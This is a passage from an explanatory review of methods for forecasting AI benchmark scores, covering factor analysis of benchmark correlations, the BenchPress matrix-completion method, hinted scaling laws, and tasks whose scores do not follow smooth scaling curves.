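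Some of this variation comes from the choice of models and tests, and some from the rule for counting. The most common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in random data of the same shape. In Zhu's data, each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The first component accounts for 9.53 units, leaving 2.47 for the other 11. The second accounts for 0.91, more than a third of the remainder, but parallel analysis excludes it because random data can produce a second component of up to 1.57. A dominant first component makes it hard for any second one to qualify, because it leaves little variance. The Bayesian information criterion, which works much like the Akaike criterion, selects four factors for the same scores.

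The first factor's share is no more stable than the count. Zhu's 74.5% comes from an analysis with three factors, because with one factor the share would be 100% by definition. Switching to log-odds raised the share to 91.8% in Zhu's data, but in Kearns's data it fell from 72% to 41% after the same switch. Forecasters should therefore be wary of citing the share as evidence that benchmarks can share a parameter.

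### Predicting economic benchmarks from the others

How well some benchmarks predict another is a better guide. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, training on four-fifths of the configurations and testing on the rest. The results are averages over the four economic benchmarks:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
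| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

The average score removed nearly 60% of the squared error that remained after using timing and scale. If date were the only link between benchmarks, as in the invented example, the average score could not do better than the date. Some of this gain may still reflect size, because the sizes of many of these models are unknown, but it is good evidence that a model's other scores contain information about its economic scores that its release date does not.

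The case for several factors over a simple average is weaker. With linear methods, several factors had a small but statistically clear advantage, which also appeared on most of the eight other benchmarks. With two methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better on all four economic benchmarks. The tree methods fitted worse overall, which is a reason to trust the linear results more, but an advantage that depends on the fitting method is a poor basis for a detailed theory of separate abilities.

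Zhu never withheld all four economic benchmarks at once, so the predictions for GDPval, a test of professional tasks, could draw on the other three, including Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Zhu acknowledges that withholding the whole group would have been a sharper test. It would also have most closely matched the problem of a forecaster who has results from one family of benchmarks and wants to predict results in another.

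That forecaster's problem would be even harder if the two families had no models in common. Zhu's method estimated how the economic benchmarks relate to one another from models tested on more than one of them.

### One ability or many improving together

Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities that developers have to improve separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

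Burnham notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Even a strong correlation between benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for either.

Departures from the general pattern are more informative. Burnham analyzed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every major benchmark. The second was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

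Burnham filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models. This assumes that models that are similar on some benchmarks are also similar on others, which could make the main components look stronger than they are. However, the pattern has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared the general index with single-field versions and found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general capability implied. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index.

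Burnham takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Burnham sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. Neither observation rules out a large shared component, and specialized training could also improve performance on other tasks.

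A better test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers had not trained models for. If scores on it followed the general component, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them, so the well-known benchmarks may not be a fair sample.

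### Which forecasts need more than a common trend

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the common factor is capability, model size or release date. Suppose that, in the invented example, a forecaster has coding scores for all three years but mathematics scores for only the first two. Both averages rose by 20 points from year 1 to year 2, and coding rose by another 20 in year 3. The forecaster therefore predicts that mathematics will also rise by 20, to an average of 70. This prediction is exactly right, although the two skills are unrelated within any year.

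This is a strong defense of pooling for forecasts of the frontier, meaning the best models at a given time. If the leading developers improve everything at once, progress in one field suggests that the money, computing power and research effort behind progress in another are still growing. Burnham thinks developers have the resources to continue this way, even if they have to pay separately for every gain on every benchmark.

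The forecast then depends on what developers spend money on as well as on the trend. If developers in year 4 put all their effort into coding, its average might rise to 90 while mathematics stayed at 70. A pooled forecast of 90 for mathematics would be 20 points too high, and no one could have predicted the error from the earlier correlation. In the deep world, mathematics would have improved too. A forecaster relying on a common trend should therefore look for evidence about its causes, such as whether developers are still buying mathematics training data.

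Comparisons between models from different years are also fairly reliable. A model that is much better at coding than one released three years earlier is probably better at mathematics too, whether the reason is capability, size or release date.

Pooling helps compare models of the same age only if their scores on different benchmarks remain correlated after adjusting for release date. If scores follow a bell curve, Krakauer's average adjusted correlation of 0.71 means that a model one standard deviation above its contemporaries on one benchmark has an 84% chance of being above their average on another. For the weakest pair, school-level word problems and graduate-level science, the adjusted correlation was 0.47, which gives a 70% chance. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%. Pooling can therefore help with these comparisons, but a forecaster who uses the unadjusted correlation will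 be overconfident.

Forecasts of how a change in training will affect scores are the least reliable. A developer may want to know how much a model's mathematics would improve if it were trained on more code, and the answer depends on whether coding and mathematical skill share a cause. Correlations between scores across finished models cannot show whether they do, even after adjustments for size and release date. The developer would have to train otherwise similar models on different amounts of code and compare their mathematics scores.

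The same problem affects forecasts from compute, because models with more compute have usually also been newer and built with better methods. On the 58 configurations with known compute, Zhu found that adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two variables overlap too much to separate. A compute slope fitted across several years may work well for next year's leading models, which will probably have more compute and better methods again. But it would overestimate the gain from giving ten times the compute to a model built with last year's methods.

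## How well pooled fits predict scores they have not seen

Researchers can test a pooled fit by holding out some scores, predicting them, and measuring the errors. How much a good result means depends on which scores they held out. One missing score is fairly easy to predict for a model with scores on thirty other benchmarks, but it is much harder to predict results for a model with a thousand times the compute of those in the fit, or for a benchmark that few models have been tested on.

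### A missing score for a tested model

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes BenchPress, a method for filling the gaps in a table of benchmark results. The table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and its 2,604 known scores fill 23.3% of the cells. BenchPress converts percentage scores to log-odds and rescales each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, the predicted score is

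overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model's offset is how far its known scores lie from the overall mean, and the benchmark's offset is defined the same way. The correction is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. Statisticians call this rank-2 matrix completion because the correction is a sum of two products. The program solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

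Suppose the log-odds on a benchmark average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a model is usually 0.8 standard deviations above average. The offsets alone predict log-odds of 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.36, or a score of 80%. If the model's two numbers are 0.5 and −1.0 and the benchmark's are 0.2 and 0.5, the products add up to −0.4. This lowers the prediction to 0.4 standard deviations above average, or a score of 71%, because the benchmark tests something the model is relatively bad at.

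The researchers chose two dimensions because that gave the smallest errors on hidden scores. Two components also explained more than 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no gaps, but those parts were small, which weakens this result. The part with the most benchmarks had only six models, which allows at most five components. In the completed table, the first dimension is general strength, with similar weights for all 133 benchmarks. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

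In the main test, the researchers hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for guessing the benchmark's average. The baseline matters because some tables are easier to predict than others. On scores from HELM, a public leaderboard, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, but guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of only 4.1 points.

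A model's general strength accounts for part of BenchPress's improvement over predicting the benchmark's average. The median error was 15.6% of the true score when predicting that average, 11.8% when predicting from the model's average standing, and 7.8% with BenchPress, so the pattern of a model's scores adds information beyond their average. This comparison did not test predictions from release date or size alone. Zhu's and Kearns's held-out tests did, and predictions from other benchmarks were more accurate.

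The researchers removed every other benchmark in the target's category, such as all the other mathematics tests, and found no detectable change in the prediction error (p = 0.73 for the error in points). The predictions got worse when they instead removed every benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target. This is fairly good evidence that results in one field help predict results in another. It doesn't show why, but the models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, so large differences in general strength may be part of the reason.

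High correlations in a sparse table can also mislead. GDPval, the test of professional tasks, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web research, but only five models had scores on both, and all five were among the strongest of their time. The researchers warn that almost any two benchmarks may correlate when the models are so few and so similar.

A method without BenchPress's two-dimensional structure was about as accurate. It fitted a separate line between the target benchmark and each of up to seven closely correlated ones, then averaged the predictions. Its median error was 4.66 points, against 4.63 for BenchPress. But it could predict only 84% of the hidden scores, because many pairs of benchmarks had too few models in common. The shared structure let BenchPress predict the rest, which were probably harder cases.

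Observational scaling laws did worse on this table, with a median error of 5.9 points when the researchers estimated capabilities from the eight benchmarks with the most scores. When they filled in the missing scores and used the whole table, the error rose to 12.2 points. The method was built for nearly complete tables, so this result is better evidence of the effect of missing data than of which method is better in general.

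### How far to trust a filled-in score

BenchPress has a median error of 4.6 points, but some errors are much larger, so it comes with a second model that estimates the risk of each prediction. The estimate depends on how many scores the AI model and the benchmark have, how closely they resemble others in the table, and how much predictions from different methods differ.

To turn a risk estimate into a 90% interval, the researchers compared the estimated risks with the actual errors on other hidden scores and chose a multiplier that made the estimates large enough to cover 90% of those errors. The intervals were about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60% would typically have a range of about 46% to 74%. This range is narrow enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but often too wide to choose between two leading models.

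Some predictions are much more reliable than others. For the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, the median error was 1.8 points. Predictions were more accurate for benchmarks with many scores and at least one other closely correlated benchmark, and for models with many scores and a similar model in the table.

Unlike a fully pooled interval, these intervals get their width from actual errors in predicting hidden scores, so a bad assumption about the structure would make them wider. The method still assumes that new scores will be about as hard to predict as the hidden ones, so an interval that works for gaps in today's table may be too narrow for next year's models.

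### A newly released model

In a harder test, the researchers predicted scores for 27 models released between early 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November. For each model, they used only scores from the 23 to 59 models released before it, plus a few of its own scores chosen at random, to predict the rest. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one of the model's own scores revealed, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

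The last two figures are too favorable because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. A typical model in this test had 34 known scores. With ten revealed, the median over all 34 falls between the seventh and eighth smallest of the 24 errors on hidden scores. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the median error on hidden scores alone would be closer to 6 points with five revealed and between 4 and 5 points with ten.

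Models with many scores are less affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, and its median error fell from 9.1 points with one revealed score to 7.0 with five and 5.7 with ten. Revealing more scores therefore reduces error, but by less than it appears to in the headline figures.

Success in this test is better evidence of a lasting connection between benchmarks than success at filling in missing scores. The program learned how benchmarks relate from older models, and those relations held well enough to be useful for newer ones. But they seem to become less reliable over time. In a separate test, the researchers predicted scores for the newest third of the models better from the middle third than from the oldest third.

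BenchPress still can't forecast a model that nobody has tested. It uses five revealed scores to estimate roughly how strong a new model is, and that strength is often what a forecaster most wants to know. Someone who has those scores can use BenchPress to decide which further tests to run. To forecast what next year's models will be able to do, a forecaster first needs another way to predict their general strength, such as the capability trend that Ho and colleagues checked with their September 2024 back-test.

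### A larger model, with help from hints

Researchers usually forecast a larger model's score before training it by fitting a curve to the scores of smaller models. If the small models all score near zero, borrowing the slope from another benchmark still leaves the curve's midpoint unknown. Researchers can estimate the midpoint by adding hints that make the same benchmark easier, as in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

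The researchers used three kinds of hint. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third method, called logit mixing, they combined the model's probabilities for each next word with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. They then fitted one law to all the hint levels:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

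C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the hint level, and σ is the logistic curve. A and L are the upper and lower limits of that curve, and F is a floor for models that have not yet started to improve. β₁ is a scaling slope shared by every hint level, and β₂ measures how much a hint helps. Together, β₁ and β₂ show how much extra compute would help as much as a hint.

Here is an invented example with no floor and limits of 0% and 100%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and a full hint adds 4:

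| Compute, relative to the smallest model | No hint | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 62% | 92% |

Suppose only the two smallest models exist. On a test of 41 problems, both would probably solve none without hints, and a curve fitted to those results could rise almost anywhere. With a full hint, they score 12% and 38%, which gives the slope of the curve. Comparing their scores with half and full hints shows how much the hints help. The forecaster can then remove the hint from the equation and predict 18% for the model with 1,000 times the compute.

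The clearest real test used Delphi, a series of open models trained on one recipe with compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A law based on logit mixing predicted this score to within 3 points when fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² operations reduced the ordinary curve's error only to 12 points, so hinted results from small models were more useful than unhinted results from much larger ones.

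Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of finished models, in tests on GSM8K, competition mathematics and part of Humanity's Last Exam. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve based on two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% for the largest Qwen2.5 model. The true score was 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

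Averaging the forecasts from the two kinds of written hint predicted the largest model's score better than an ordinary curve did in 17 of 19 comparisons. Those comparisons left out benchmarks on which every model scored above zero without hints. Ordinary curves have more nonzero scores to fit on those benchmarks, so the gap would probably be smaller on a typical benchmark.

The forecasts are also sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Delphi had three runs at every level of compute except the largest, and averaging them gave a mean error of 3.3 points across nine sets of training models. Using only the original run at most levels raised the mean error to 10.2 points. Hints reduce the problem of scores near zero, but they do not remove the noise in a single small model.

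### Pooled and separate fits compared directly

The hinted forecasts allow a direct comparison between pooled and separate fits, because both used the same small models and unhinted scores to predict the scores of the same larger models. The pooled fit predicted clearly better, but it also had more data, since the separate fit could not use the hinted results. The gain therefore came from the additional measurements together with a law relating them to the original benchmark.

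When the aim was to describe known scores instead of predicting new ones, the shared law did worse with two of the three kinds of hint. The researchers compared it with separate curves for each model and each hint level:

| Kind of hint | Average error, one shared law | Average error, separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| Solution with hidden words | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
| First part of the solution | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
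| Logit mixing | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

The separate curves had between 42 and 102 parameters for each family of models, while the shared law had six, so the curves' closer fit is unsurprising. But some of the difference comes from a fault in the law, which assumes that one unit of hint is always worth the same increase in compute. In Delphi's results, that increase changes near the floor. A forecaster might accept up to 1.7 points of extra error in describing the data in return for a much better forecast.

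The researchers could detect this fault because they controlled the hints and ran every model at every hint level, which let them check whether the curves had the same slope. A forecaster who wants to link coding with mathematics can't gradually turn one test into the other. The success of hints is strong evidence that easier versions of a benchmark constrain the original, but not that two unrelated benchmarks share a slope.

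In the closest comparison across different benchmarks, separate curves with a level for each family usually predicted unseen scores more accurately than Cai and colleagues' shared skills, although the intervals from the shared-skills model performed well. Pooling was most useful in the hinted tests, where the benchmark's own early results contained almost no information.

### A control that adds no information

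Making a test easier does not always help. *Hinted Scaling Laws* includes a control called answer mixing, which replaces the model's answer with the correct one a fraction H of the time. If the model scores a without help, its score becomes

H + (1 − H) × a

With H at 0.5, a model that would have scored 0% gets 50%, and one that would have scored 2% gets 51%. The new scores are in the middle of the range, rise smoothly with H, and correlate perfectly with the original scores. But they add no information, because anyone who knows *a* can calculate them without running the test.

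The paper proves that mixed scores can't improve the best possible forecast, because they can be calculated from the unhinted scores. Any method that uses the mixed scores could therefore produce the same forecasts from the unhinted ones. If all the small models score exactly zero without hints, their mixed scores are identical and don't reduce the uncertainty about the larger model's score.

Real hints work because models with the same unaided score can differ in how well they use a partial solution. Delphi models score near the floor on GSM8K until about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scores above 7%, and larger models generally score higher. Hints don't guarantee these differences, so the differences are evidence about the models.

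If a forecaster calculated mathematics scores from coding scores by a fixed rule and fed both into a joint model, the two benchmarks would appear to agree perfectly. The calculated scores might narrow the error bars, but they would contain no information about mathematics.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Pooled scaling laws usually assume that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often a simple curve describes the change in scores as models' loss falls, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

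On some of the other 28 tasks, scores fell as models got better, or rose for a while and then fell. Other tasks showed no trend, or were so noisy that a trend was hard to see. On still others, scores stayed low and then suddenly rose. A slope estimated from the 18 regular tasks would predict scores on most of these tasks poorly, and fitting a single slope to all 46 would hide the differences between them.

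The 39% figure probably understates how many tasks a logistic curve could describe. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part at the bottom, but a logistic curve is S-shaped. The finding is a bigger problem for forecasting from the flat part alone than for describing a complete set of results.

The trend can also depend on how researchers run the test. A second study included ten of the tasks and used some of the same training data, but three of those tasks followed noticeably different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used more answer options. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. A shared slope that fits one version of a benchmark may therefore not fit another.

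The third case suggests that some irregularity comes from a lack of data. The second study found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but its models covered only a narrow range of loss. The first study covered a wider range and found a trend. Pooling could help with a short series like this if the other benchmarks behave similarly, but it would pull the estimate in the wrong direction if the series were truly flat or falling.

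Researchers often plot benchmark scores against loss on a fixed sample of text so that they can compare models trained on different data, but the choice of sample can reverse the comparison. When Lourie and colleagues changed the sample from web pages to computer code, the training data that had looked better for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, looked worse. A slope measured against loss can therefore depend on the choice of text, a problem that measuring against compute avoids.

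Lourie and colleagues drew on two earlier projects and describe their result as a limit of current practice. Better measurement might make more tasks predictable, as hints did for GSM8K. Until then, they advise researchers to check that their own results follow a predictable trend before relying on one. This check is more important for a pooled fit, because one irregular task can affect the forecasts for all the others.

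### Dropping the fixed curve

The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead learns the curves from 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20% of training and predicts those for the remaining 80%. Its input also includes how well the partly trained model predicts each word in a sample of text, whereas ordinary scaling laws use only the average.

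Its overall error was 44% below that of logistic curves fitted separately to each task, but the improvement varied a lot between tasks. All the figures below are average errors in percentage points:

| Test | Average of earlier runs | Logistic curve | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

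On MMLU, the logistic curve was hardly more accurate than guessing the average score from earlier runs. Its error was about four times as large for models with different training data and designs as for repeats of familiar runs. The network had the lowest error on the unfamiliar models too, although it was trained only on models with up to one billion parameters and some test models had up to 12 billion.

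The comparison gives each side a different advantage. The logistic curves used the true future loss, which a forecaster would have to estimate, but only the network used early scores from the run being predicted. Someone who has seen a model reach 60% can make a better guess about its next score than someone who knows only its loss.

Most of the new network's improvement came from combining early scores with what it had learned from other language models. A version that ignored the word-by-word predictions still achieved about 90% of the full improvement. Early scores alone do not explain this, because an existing network that also sees them, but was trained on many kinds of artificial learning curves, did about as well as the logistic curves.

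These results are stronger evidence against fixed curves than against pooling, since the network still shares what it learns across tasks. Its uncertainty estimates were also reasonable, with 77.6% of the later scores falling in the range that should have contained 80%. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. The tests are all multiple-choice or similar, so they do not show how well the method would work on long coding tasks.

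### A benchmark outside the fit

The hardest test is to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the fit entirely. The same researchers randomly removed 13 of the 66 tasks and trained the network on the other 53. Its errors on the 13 missing tasks were slightly lower than when it had trained on all 66, and lower than those of logistic curves fitted directly to the 13 tasks.

This result supports pooling, because a network trained on other tasks predicted scores better than a curve fitted to the task itself. But the missing tasks were fairly similar to the ones it had trained on. The full set appears to consist of nine separate tests and the 57 subjects of MMLU, so a random choice of 13 would include about 11 MMLU subjects, and the network had usually trained on dozens of closely related ones. Removing all of MMLU at once would be a fairer test of whether scores in one field help predict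 scores in another.

The network's inputs also included early scores on each missing task, so it could predict how a series would continue without estimating the task's difficulty from scratch. Forecasting scores on a new benchmark with no results is a different problem, because other learning curves do not indicate where the new one will start.

BenchPress gives an idea of how quickly a benchmark's own results help. The researchers took 23 well-covered benchmarks, hid most of the scores on one at a time, and predicted ten hidden scores from the few that remained and the rest of the table:

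| Known scores on the target benchmark | Median error | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 32 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 25 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 23 points |

Five results were enough for a useful central estimate, because the table already showed how strong the other models were. The interval was still wide, and going from five results to ten narrowed it much more than going from ten to twenty. With no results on a benchmark, BenchPress has no average to start from and cannot distinguish an easy benchmark from a nearly impossible one.
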